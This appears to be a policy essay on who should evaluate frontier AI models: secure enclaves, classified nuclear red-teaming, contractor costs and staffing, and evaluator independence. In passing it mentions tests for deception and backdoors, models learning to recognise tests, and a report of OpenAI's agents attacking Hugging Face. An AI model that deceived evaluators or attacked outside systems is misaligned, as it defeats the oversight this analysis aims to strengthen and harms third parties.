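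2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Both sides check that the fingerprint matches software they trust.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads the test questions and the code that marks the answers.
4. Both sides approve the code before it runs. Either side can hide parts of its own code if those parts call only approved functions that can't send data out.
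5. The evaluator receives the results, and the enclave shuts down.

Trask and colleagues tested double-blind evaluation on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed Google model. AVERI used private questions from a safety benchmark, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the weights, and that Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the replies. OpenMined is the nonprofit that develops PySyft, the software that managed the exchange.

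This was a considerable advance on a 2024 trial with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of real secrets. The trial took 28 minutes. The transfer and computation took just over one minute, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The outside researcher could also see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

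Enclaves still have limits. Flash Lite is one of Google's lighter models, and the 2024 trial's organizers warned that the timing of messages between chips in a large cluster could leak information. The Gemini pilot also tested only prompts and replies, not probing or steering a model's internal activity, which Trask and colleagues mention among the tests for which evaluators want the weights.

The guarantee also depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not colluding. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, warns that enclaves are not designed to withstand an attacker with physical access to the machine. In the Gemini pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators were hiding their questions from the company that had the hardware. That may be acceptable for a benchmark, but a government with classified questions would want a different host.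 It would also need to protect the questions before they reached the enclave and the answers after they left, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends for confidential computing in general.

Tlaie and Farrell classify tests by the depth of access they require. Applied to the three arrangements, their classification gives roughly this picture:

| Arrangement | Tests it permits | What remains exposed |
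|---|---|---|
| Developer's premises | Potentially all of them, including tracing a behavior through the model's circuits, searching gradients for backdoors, and comparing safety before and after fine-tuning | Whatever evaluators remember or write down |
| Restricted interface | Red-teaming and chain-of-thought checks; finding and steering concepts if it returns internal activity; gradient and fine-tuning tests only if it offers those functions | The evaluator's questions |
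| Secure enclave | Red-teaming and benchmarks so far; deeper tests in principle, if both sides approve the code | The results, and the hardware if someone attacks it physically |

The US government is studying these methods too. In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes research on evaluations in which the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential for reasons such as intellectual property and national security. The research will inform voluntary standards.

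If these methods become routine, the need to protect weights will be a weaker reason to prefer officials over contractors, because no outsider will have to hold a copy. The methods do much less to protect dangerous findings. An enclave can hide a transcript from the developer and the cloud company, but somebody still has to read it to decide how dangerous the model is.

### Testing Claude for nuclear secrets

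Nuclear weapons are the clearest case in which evaluators need classified knowledge. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after US nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming its Claude models in a secure environment.

Testers without clearances could have asked Claude the same questions, but they would have struggled to mark the answers because they might not know whether a technical detail was a harmless textbook fact, a real secret or a confident mistake. If they ran the test and sent the answers to a cleared expert, they would still have read any secret the model got right.

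The NNSA then put some of its knowledge into a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that flags suspicious conversations.

The NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. Anthropic generated the prompts from examples the NNSA had supplied, and the NNSA checked that the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts.

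The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. About 73% of the prompts must therefore have concerned weapons. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations would still have about a one-in-five chance of flagging none of them. In real use, the classifier did wrongly flag some conversations about events in the Middle East. The artificial prompts protected both sides' information, but they were a less realistic test than real conversations.

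In Digi24's *Guvernul SUA se teme că AI-ul ar putea crea o armă nucleară*, a Romanian account of a *Wired* story, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute questions whether largely unregulated companies should have access to such important national security information. The indicator list is a weak example of that danger because the NNSA chose what to put in it. But Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the two organizations have also been looking for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments.

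### Clearance without a government job

The nuclear tests needed people with clearances, but not all of them had to be officials. Private contractors run the national laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so many of the scientists with the relevant knowledge are not federal employees. Companies also help run the computers that hold nuclear secrets. The NNSA (2026) announced in June that it had set up a cloud system with Amazon Web Services for Secret/Restricted Data, a category that includes information about nuclear weapons.

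A security clearance is a government's decision that it can trust someone with secrets up to a certain level. People who hold one may still see only what their work requires. In the United States, a company also needs its own clearance. A government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor the company, normally because a contract requires access to classified information.

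Contractors appointed by the government can get security clearances more easily than evaluators hired by developers, because a government contract can provide the reason for a clearance and a contract with a developer usually doesn't. Federally funded research centers such as Lincoln Laboratory already do classified work, so they could start sooner than a new firm. The need for classified knowledge is therefore a good argument against using ordinary private evaluators, but not against using contractors with the right clearances.

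Requiring clearances for every deep-access test would exclude skilled people, though, because US clearances are generally open only to citizens and many AI researchers in the United States are not citizens. The requirement would bring little benefit when testing whether a model deceives its operators, which rarely requires classified knowledge. Tlaie and Farrell, like Cantwell, see public evaluators as particularly suited to national security. The public side could include contractors with clearances, and government can combine expertise from several agencies. NIST has its testing center coordinate evaluations with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies.

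### Leaks from contractors and governments

Contractors have already been a weak point. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors got into the restricted Mythos model in 2026 and gave colleagues access. The group guessed the model's online location, partly from naming patterns that had leaked when hackers broke into another supplier, Mercor, a recruitment company that handled data for AI developers. They reportedly used Mythos only for simple tasks such as building websites.

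Governments have lost sensitive material too. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and a month later attackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed the theft of background-check records on 21.5 million people, including applicants for security clearances.

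More recent evidence shows that even classified systems have weaknesses. NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*, an Associated Press story, reports that Mythos found flaws in highly sensitive government systems within hours during a test. Senator Mark Warner went further, saying it "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in that time. An unnamed official cautioned that the model could not necessarily exploit the flaws as quickly as it found them. Although this was an authorized test and not a leak, it is a reason to check an agency's security as carefully as a contractor's.

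Nobody has comparable records for agencies and private firms, so these cases don't show which type of evaluator leaks more often. An agency can usually afford stronger defenses than a small nonprofit, but it also holds more information that foreign spies want. Each evaluator should be judged on whether it can resist the attackers it is likely to face. Tlaie and Farrell rank attackers on a scale from hobby hackers to well-funded state campaigns. A small evaluator might be safe enough for a test that exposes only prompts and replies, but not for one whose results a foreign government would try to steal.

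Developers also have reason to worry about what officials might do with information that never leaks. An agency could pass a company's methods to another part of government, or use them itself. For example, an intelligence agency that learned how to defeat a model's safeguards might use that knowledge in its own operations. The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, but it doesn't stop an agency from using what it has learned.

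Anthropic's dispute with the US government makes this worry easier to understand. Business Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the government retaliated by putting it on a national security blacklist. In June 2026 the government also ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of its latest models, citing national security. Neither this story nor the Associated Press story shows that officials used confidential test results against the company.

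Developers have nevertheless shared a great deal with officials, including, in Anthropic's case, models with no safeguards. A written agreement could make such sharing safer by limiting the use of the information to safety work and naming the agencies that may see it. An appointed contractor could also keep the most sensitive details and give officials only the findings they need for a decision, as long as a few officials could still inspect the rest.

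## What verification costs and who can meet the cost

Deep-access evaluation has two costs. Verification cost is what an evaluator spends, in staff, time, money and computing, to find out whether a developer's claim is true. Supervision cost is what the government spends to find out whether the evaluator did that work properly. A government that appoints contractors still has to pay for expertise, because officials can inspect a contractor's work only if the government employs people who understand it.

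Stein and colleagues count high verification cost among their reasons for involving public bodies. A contractor could run the same test for the same money, so the argument makes more sense if it also counts the cost of supervising the contractor. A long, laborious test gives a contractor many chances to save money by doing it less well, and the government might have to repeat much of the work to notice.

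### When contracting out works

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) presents an economic model of when a government should provide a service with its own employees and when it should hire a contractor. The model starts from the fact that no contract can describe everything the government wants, so whoever controls the operation decides what to do about whatever the contract leaves out.

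In the model, a provider can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. Cutting costs saves c(e) but does damage b(e) to quality. Improving quality adds β(i), after subtracting what the improvement costs to run. The public's benefit B and the provider's cost C are therefore:

B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e)

B₀ and C₀ are the benefit and cost of the basic service in the contract. Both sides can see the damage b(e), but neither can prove it to a court, so the contract can't penalize it.

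For society as a whole, the best choice of *e* and *i* maximizes c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i. Neither kind of provider makes that choice:

- A contractor can cut costs without asking anyone. It keeps the whole saving and ignores the damage. To earn more for an improvement it must bargain with the government, and Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides split the gain equally. The contractor therefore maximizes c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i.
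- A government employee needs permission for either kind of change, so the damage counts in the bargaining. But the employee gets only a fraction of any gain, and maximizes (λ/2)[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i. The number λ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the gain would be lost if the government replaced the employee.

In this model, the contractor cuts costs too much and improves quality too little. The employee does too little of both, and never improves quality more than the contractor would. Contracting out is always cheaper, but quality can be higher or lower than with the employee.

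An invented example shows how the choice depends on the damage done by cost-cutting. Suppose that c(e) = 4√e and β(i) = 4√i, and that each dollar saved destroys θ dollars' worth of quality. The contractor then adds 7 − 8θ to the value of the basic service, and an irreplaceable employee (λ = 1) adds 3 + 3(1 − θ)². If cost-cutting does no damage, the contractor adds 7 and the employee adds 6. If each dollar saved destroys 90 cents of quality, the contractor's service is worth slightly less than the basic one, while the employee still adds about 3. The two are equal at θ = ⅓. If the government could keep half of the gain without the employee (λ = ½), the employee would have less reason to make an effort, and contracting out would be better until θ reached about 0.63.

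Hart and colleagues apply the model to real services. A garbage company that hires cheap staff does little harm, so contracting out works well. A weapons manufacturer could do a lot of harm by skimping on quality, but the buyer can write performance requirements into the contract and test the weapon against them. The manufacturer also has more reason than an official to invent better weapons.

The work of running a prison is much harder to specify in a contract. In a Tennessee comparison, a private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff over 15 months, against 21 and 51 at two state prisons, although the prisons may have counted differently. ESMOR, a company that ran an immigration detention center in New Jersey, won its contract partly by planning to pay lower wages than a rival. The contract allowed it to hire guards who had previously guarded warehouses, but it broke the contract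 by neglecting their training. Immigration officials worked at the center, yet the government failed to enforce even the explicit terms, and in June 1995 the detainees rioted. Supervision can therefore fail because the government makes too little effort, even when it has the information it needs.

### Applying the model to a white-box test

A contract for a white-box test could require the contractor to run 500 tasks, record the model's internal activity at chosen layers, fine-tune the model on a given dataset and deliver the logs by a certain date, but it couldn't easily specify how thoroughly to investigate the results. A researcher who notices an odd pattern of activity might spend a week tracing it or dismiss it as noise. A contractor on a fixed fee saves money if the researcher dismisses it, or if junior staff skim the transcripts. The contractor would then report that it found no evidence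 of deception, as would a thorough team that had tested a safe model.

Even tests without white-box tools are hard to specify. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor says there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act. Older methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, and would miss a serious mistake along the way. A contract that paid evaluators for correctly checking the final result would encourage such superficial tests.

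The hidden damage from cutting costs, b(e), is large, and may be larger than Hart and colleagues allow. They assume that this damage never exceeds the saving. That assumption fails badly if a contractor saves $50,000 by ending a search early and so misses a model's ability to help with a biological attack. This strengthens the case for using government employees.

But the possible improvement β(i) is large too, since methods for reading a model's internals are at an early stage and a better one would be very valuable. White-box testing is therefore more like running a school than running a prison. For schools, Hart and colleagues think that both cost-cutting and innovation matter, and their results give no clear answer. The outcome then depends on λ. Researchers who can do this work are scarce, so a government that lost one would lose much of what that person was developing, which puts λ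 close to 1 and favors employees again. In Hart and colleagues' model, though, the employee bargains for a share of the gain, which a civil servant on a fixed pay scale mostly can't do. Pride in the work may make up for this, but the model doesn't include it.

A government can also make the quality of a contractor's work easier to see. It could plant a backdoor in a practice model and check whether the contractor finds it, which would give part of the search something like a weapon's performance requirement. It could also own the testing software and keep every log, so that contractors worked in a system officials controlled. Neither measure would reveal that a contractor had missed a new kind of flaw, since officials can only plant flaws they have thought of.

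By this reasoning, question-writing, fixed benchmarks and software are well suited to contracting out. Open-ended searches of a model's internals should stay with government staff, or with contractors working alongside skilled officials.

### How many people it would take

Stein and colleagues estimated staffing in two ways. First, they divided the number of auditing staff at regulators in other industries by each industry's revenue, then multiplied the result by $25 billion, their figure for US generative AI revenue in 2024. The table shows this calculation for five of their cases and adds the staffing it would give if revenue were $100 billion.

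| Regime | Regulator's staff per $1 billion of revenue | Staff for a $25 billion AI industry | Staff for a $100 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant cybersecurity | 66.67 | 1,667 | 6,667 |
| Aircraft airworthiness | 28.92 | 723 | 2,892 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | 13.58 | 340 | 1,358 |
| Medical devices | 6.54 | 164 | 654 |
| Credit ratings of securities | 0.19 | 5 | 19 |

Stein and colleagues concluded that a public body doing critical tests itself would need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States. This fairly summarizes the aviation and medical figures, but the method is very crude because the estimate scales with AI revenue. That revenue has grown quickly since 2024, and each doubling would double the estimate even if developers released no more models. Revenue rises when more customers use the same model, but the added customers don't require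 another white-box test. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that industry size doesn't necessarily track the demand for audits.

The revenue figures aren't comparable either. The divisor for aviation is the sales of the commercial aircraft business, but for nuclear plants and the power grid it is only what those industries spend on cybersecurity, a far smaller sum that raises the ratio. That is probably why power grid cybersecurity appears to need more staff than medical devices, although the power grid's regulator leaves the audits to others. The nuclear figure also contains an error. The appendix lists 36 staff and $0.36 billion, which is 100 staff per billion dollars, not 66.67.

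For their other, more useful estimate, they asked 11 people at developers, regulators, universities and nonprofits how much labor it would take to audit one model, or one major update, if the risks proved serious. An automated benchmark would take 1 to 3 people for a week. Expert red-teaming for biological or nuclear risks would take 10 to 100 people for a month, as would a white-box search for abilities such as deception or self-replication. Judging the evidence would take another 3 to 20 people for a month, and managing the project would take another 2 to 5.

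Without the benchmark, these total 25 to 225 person-months per model. If developers released 20 models or major updates a year that deserved this treatment, the work would occupy about 42 to 375 people full time. The upper end is consistent with "hundreds," and the lower end is well within what one institute can employ. The range is wide mainly because the technology keeps changing and the threats are complex. The experts answered in the first half of 2024, and AI agents can now do some of the labor, such as sorting transcripts, which probably moves part of the cost from salaries to computing.

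IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that each technical employee would cost about $350,000 a year. This includes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, plus other costs. At that rate, a month of one person's time costs about $29,000. Labor costs roughly $290,000 to $2.9 million for a single deep test and $0.7 million to $6.6 million for the full set of tests on one model.

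### What evaluators have to spend

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the best-funded government evaluator. It reports a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. It also has more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for it (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

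The American center, CAISI, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to the Associated Press. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, puts the ratio at almost six to one because it also counts toward CAISI's budget half of a $10 million government technology loan spread over two years. The same article says UK AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

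IFP estimates that the center would need $26 million a year for a limited version of its job and $84 million to do everything the White House asks of it in the 2025 AI Action Plan, which includes testing, setting standards and tracking foreign models. IFP adds 10% to staff costs for overhead, then adds 10% of that total for contractors and grants and 8% of it for computing. Working backward, $84 million would pay for about 185 people and $5.7 million of computing, and the center's current $10 million would pay for about 22 people. A team of 22 could not do the full set of deep tests on 20 models a year, even at the low end of the experts' range.

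The larger budget would bring the center's funding close to UK AISI's current level. IFP compares the larger budget to the price of one F-35 fighter. It also calculates that the center would get $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on this work as Britain does.

Members of both parties support more money for the center, but the proposed amounts vary. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request to raise the center's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, while overall funding for NIST's laboratory programs would fall from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. A House bill would provide $20 million. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, but he withdrew an amendment for that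 amount. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money, though a developer has its own reasons for preferring one federal tester to many state rules.

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers, but its evaluation unit had only 36 people when those powers took effect, and its entire tender for technical help is worth less than two months of UK AISI's budget. Its power to order access to weights and source code is of little use when nobody is available to examine them.

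Nonprofits such as METR don't have a government's budget or a right to use a national supercomputer. But they can do good work on a small budget by choosing a few questions, because nobody requires them to test every model for every danger. A government evaluator with a statutory duty to do so would not have that freedom.

### Pay and hiring

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that testing experts are especially hard to recruit because they could easily earn more in the private sector. UK AISI supplements civil service pay with a technical allowance. Its job notice, *Expression of Interest*, lists most technical offers at between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top level, base salary is only £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The American center can pay senior scientists more than the ordinary federal maximum, but only by using special hiring authorities.

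Private prisons were about 10% cheaper than public ones, mainly because they paid guards less. But a private AI evaluator competes with developers for staff and may well pay more than an agency, so a government shouldn't expect contractors to save it money on equally qualified staff. If a contractor's bid is much lower, it may plan to use fewer or less experienced people, so officials should ask how many people it will use and how experienced they are.

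Nationality rules affect hiring as much as pay does. UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* requires US citizenship, and in September 2026 it listed six teams, none of them hiring. UK AISI's careers page listed no open technical roles either. It also describes Geoffrey Irving as the institute's former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director, so generous public funding doesn't keep everyone.

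Government can respond to the shortage by borrowing people. Kratsios wants experts to come for "tours of duty," and the American center has offered guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits. UK AISI uses consulting contracts and secondments, in which staff keep their jobs elsewhere. Federal agencies can also lend each other employees or pay the center to evaluate models for them. IFP suggests developing chemical, biological and nuclear tests with the Energy and Homeland Security departments, which already have the specialists.

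Borrowing staff is a good way to fill particular gaps, but IFP doubts that it could support even a limited center. NIST, the parent agency, has few people to lend. CyberScoop reports that it has shed more than 700 positions since President Trump returned to office. People on short tours also need time to learn the tools, and they take that knowledge with them when they leave. A team that replaced everyone each year would struggle to develop the judgment that supervision requires, so borrowed staff need a permanent core to join.

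### How many days evaluators get

Evaluators are short of time before a release, as well as staff. Outside evaluators had about a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by January 2026 none appeared to have had more than 20 business days with any model.

A short window raises the number of people needed at once. Work that would take 10 people a month takes about 42 people in five working days, and work for 100 people takes about 420. Much of the work can't be divided among more people. A team has to finish fine-tuning a model before anyone can examine what the fine-tuning changed, and a researcher who finds something strange on the fourth day needs more than one further day to explain it. Extending the window from one week to four would help most evaluators more than doubling their staff would. It would delay the developer but cost the public nothing.

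Evaluators can save some of this time by preparing tests and staff before a model arrives. Continuous access to versions saved during training would save more, because evaluators could then spend the final weeks on what had changed since the last version.

### One large evaluator or several

The costs of testing are mostly fixed. An evaluator needs secure rooms, vetted staff, computing and a set of private tests whether it examines two models or twenty. IFP would give $24.6 million of its larger budget to developing tests and standards, and $13.7 million to monitoring the field and running the tests. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, three evaluators that each built their own facilities and tests would spend a lot of money to examine the same few models. One well-funded body could spread the cost over all those models, and its staff would see every developer's mistakes.

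IFP expects finished test suites to last for many years before they need major updates. That seems optimistic, given how quickly new models master old tests and learn to recognize them. But if evaluators have to replace the tests every year, the argument for sharing them is stronger, because the fixed cost recurs every year. Sharing doesn't require a single evaluator. UK AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, and several organizations can build on it. The private questions are harder to share because each additional organization that holds them could leak them.

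Frequent releases, however, are a reason to use outside experts. Two developers may finish models in the same week, and an institute staffed for the average month would then have too few people. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping some spare capacity or a pool of pre-approved outside experts. Spare staff could always develop tests, but bringing in outside experts for an occasional rush would be cheaper than keeping a permanent staff large enough for the busiest week.

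The scarcity of specialists doesn't clearly favor putting evaluations in a single institute. If only a few dozen people can search a model's internals well, dividing them among five evaluators might leave none with an effective team. But a single institute would solve that only if the specialists agreed to join. Some can't work for the American center because they aren't citizens, others want to publish freely or live elsewhere, and others won't accept the pay. Several employers can probably attract more of these people than one agency, and the government can still bring them together to work on the same test.

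The most economical arrangement is a permanent public team with contractors on call for specialties and busy periods. The team would build the tests that are kept private, run the searches whose quality is hardest to check, and know enough to supervise the contractors. Its size should depend on how many models need deep tests and how many days are available for each, since the industry's revenue is a poor guide to either. A small country might do better to pay for a share of another government's team than to build its own.

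Cost need not prevent this. Stein and colleagues propose paying for evaluation with a mix of public money and industry fees. The $84 million that IFP recommends is about a third of one percent of the $25 billion that Stein and colleagues used for the American industry in 2024, so a levy at that rate would cover the whole budget. For now, the largest sum committed to deep-access evaluation comes from private companies. Anthropic and Accenture's plans for embedded evaluation come to at least $400 million a year, more than four times what Britain spends on UK AISI, and part of that money will pass directly from a developer to the people examining its models.

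## Whether private evaluators stay independent of developers

Anthropic's payments to Accenture create a conflict of interest, but developers can also influence a verdict without paying the evaluator. They can choose one they expect to be lenient, limit what it sees, or not invite it back. Even a nonprofit that takes no money from developers depends on them for access.

A developer can influence an evaluator's report without anyone lying. Evaluators make many judgment calls, such as whether an odd result deserves another week of work, or whether to call a risk "low" or "moderate." An evaluator that gives the developer the benefit of the doubt every time can write a reassuring report in which every sentence is true.

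Frontier AI evaluation is too new, and covers too few developers, for anyone to measure how much these incentives distort it. But other industries have relied on private inspectors for decades, and economists have measured the effects of letting companies hire and pay their own inspectors.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The most rigorous evidence comes from a two-year randomized trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

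Factories there normally hire and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year. The state had already tried to keep these auditors honest. It recertified them every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could revoke their certification for false reports. Even so, 29% of readings wrongly showed a plant to be within the legal limit. An audit typically cost about 24,000 rupees, less than the cost of collecting and analyzing the samples, so some auditors probably did not take them all.

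The trial covered 473 plants. About half kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

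False reports of compliance fell by 80%, to about 6% of readings. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they expected the regulator to receive honest reports. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants the researchers assigned to them than at the plants that hired them. So the main problem was the incentives, and replacing dishonest firms with honest ones would probably not have solved it for long.

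Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would attract customers even with occasional checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of the measurements, and auditors could keep a generous fee without doing the work if nobody checked it.

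An AI evaluation is harder to repeat than a pollution reading. Engineers can measure the same pollutant at the same outlet a few days later, but a second team searching a model's internals might find a flaw that the first team missed, through luck or a different method. Tying evaluators' pay to accuracy would therefore be risky for open-ended searches. Results with definite answers, such as how often a model completed a hacking task, would be easier to recheck.

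The trial also suggests that Illinois's ban on fees that depend on the result is fairly weak protection while developers still choose their auditors.

### Competition for lenient tests

In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions at prices the state fixes. Many also sell repairs, so they want drivers to come back. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and found that each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars fail, so each additional competitor meant that about one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead.

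Cleaner cars probably don't explain the extra passes. Garages that tested only company fleets, and so had no customers to lose, did not pass more cars when they had competitors nearby. New garages, which had to win customers, responded about four times as strongly to competition as established ones. The effect was concentrated in cars from before the 2001 model year, for which the testing rules made it easier to fake a pass, and it almost disappeared in newer cars.

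Inspectors can also weaken the effect of a stricter standard. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. If a government lowered a danger threshold for AI models and results soon clustered just below it, officials should check the tests before crediting the developers.

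Competition had a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many companies may test cars in each area. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) studied more than 15 million inspections and found that pass rates at existing companies rose by nearly 10 percentage points when a new competitor entered their area. The pass rate for emissions rose from 90% to about 95%, so the companies rejected only half as many polluting cars. Air pollution in these areas rose by about 20%.

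The change was largest where a company had previously had no competitor. This may explain why Bennett and colleagues found such a small effect in New York, since one more garage makes little difference where garages already compete heavily. Barahona and colleagues recommend letting companies bid for the right to be the only tester in an area, or assigning drivers to particular stations. Either way, drivers could not easily switch to a more lenient station.

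These findings weaken the case for a regulatory market in AI. Hadfield and Clark want licensed regulators to compete on price and convenience while the government holds quality constant. Chile's government enforced its testing rules intensively, yet a single competitor was enough to lower standards.

A monopoly would protect an AI evaluator's independence less than it protects a Chilean testing company's. The testing company has thousands of customers, so it can risk displeasing any one of them. An AI evaluator might have five, and in a voluntary scheme any of them could leave. A single evaluator would therefore need a law requiring developers to use it. Several evaluators could still test the same model, as long as the developer couldn't choose among them.

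### Boeing and medical devices

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has gone further and let a manufacturer's own employees act as inspectors. Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf. About 1,500 of them worked in this program, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading caused software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

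The House Transportation Committee's final report, from September 2020, found that some of the Boeing employees representing the FAA knew about safety problems and did not tell the agency. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as catastrophic. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey cited in the report, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure." An international panel convened by the FAA concluded in 2019 that the agency knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

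Stein and colleagues classify aircraft certification as a regime in which the public body takes part in every step. Yet the FAA left a critical check on the 737 MAX to the manufacturer. In 2020, Congress let such delegation continue, but it required the FAA to approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf and introduced penalties for interfering with their work.

Embedded AI evaluators won't be the developer's employees, so they will be less compromised than evaluators who are. But they will work every day alongside the people whose decisions they judge, so they will need a way to report concerns to someone outside the company without asking its permission.

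The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has delegated more cautiously. Since the late 1990s it has let accredited outside organizations review applications for some medical devices. The manufacturer picks and pays the reviewer, but the reviewer only recommends a decision, and the FDA makes the final one. Congress originally excluded the riskiest devices and those that sustain life or stay in the body permanently.

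FDA staff often repeated much of the reviewers' work, and in 2017 the agency agreed to try to stop doing this routinely. Repeating the work limited the harm a lenient reviewer could do, but it reduced the time a manufacturer could save by paying for a review, and few applications went through the program. A government that fully repeated every AI evaluation would face the same problem. The Gujarat trial greatly reduced false reports by rechecking only one reading in five.

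### A captured public inspector

Government inspectors can also become too close to the industry they oversee. The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, both regulated offshore drilling and collected the government's revenue from oil leases when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that the pursuit of revenue had undermined safety oversight for years, and that the agency lacked the resources and expertise to regulate deepwater drilling properly.

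The Interior Department's inspector general found personal conflicts of interest at the agency's office in Lake Charles, Louisiana. Inspectors there had accepted sports tickets and hunting trips from companies they regulated. One carried out four inspections of a company's platforms while negotiating a job with it, and reported no violations. These findings show that a company can influence inspectors it neither chooses nor pays, though they don't show that stricter inspectors would have prevented the explosion.

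After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the US government separated the collection of offshore drilling revenue from safety regulation, because one agency had been responsible for both. A similar conflict of interest could arise in AI testing, since the government's testing center is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. Officials can come under pressure from politicians as well as from companies.

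### Who pays AI evaluators

METR tries hard to avoid depending on developers' money. Its funding comes mainly from donations, with some from UK AISI and a small contract with the EU AI Office. METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so a nonprofit can pay for serious work this way, at least while donors remain interested.

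Developers give METR free use of their models. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR investigated using roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, which it disclosed in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The credits equaled only about 0.5% of the money METR had recently raised, but such credits could become a source of pressure if METR came to rely on them for most of its experiments.

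Donors to private evaluators may have a financial interest in developers. METR has received grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led an early investment round in Anthropic. A rule against accepting money from developers and their employees doesn't exclude money from developers' investors, though these grants aren't evidence of bias in METR's work.

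Apollo Research also started with philanthropic grants and needs developers to let it test unreleased models. Commercial testers such as Accenture and Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, depend on developers for income as well as access.

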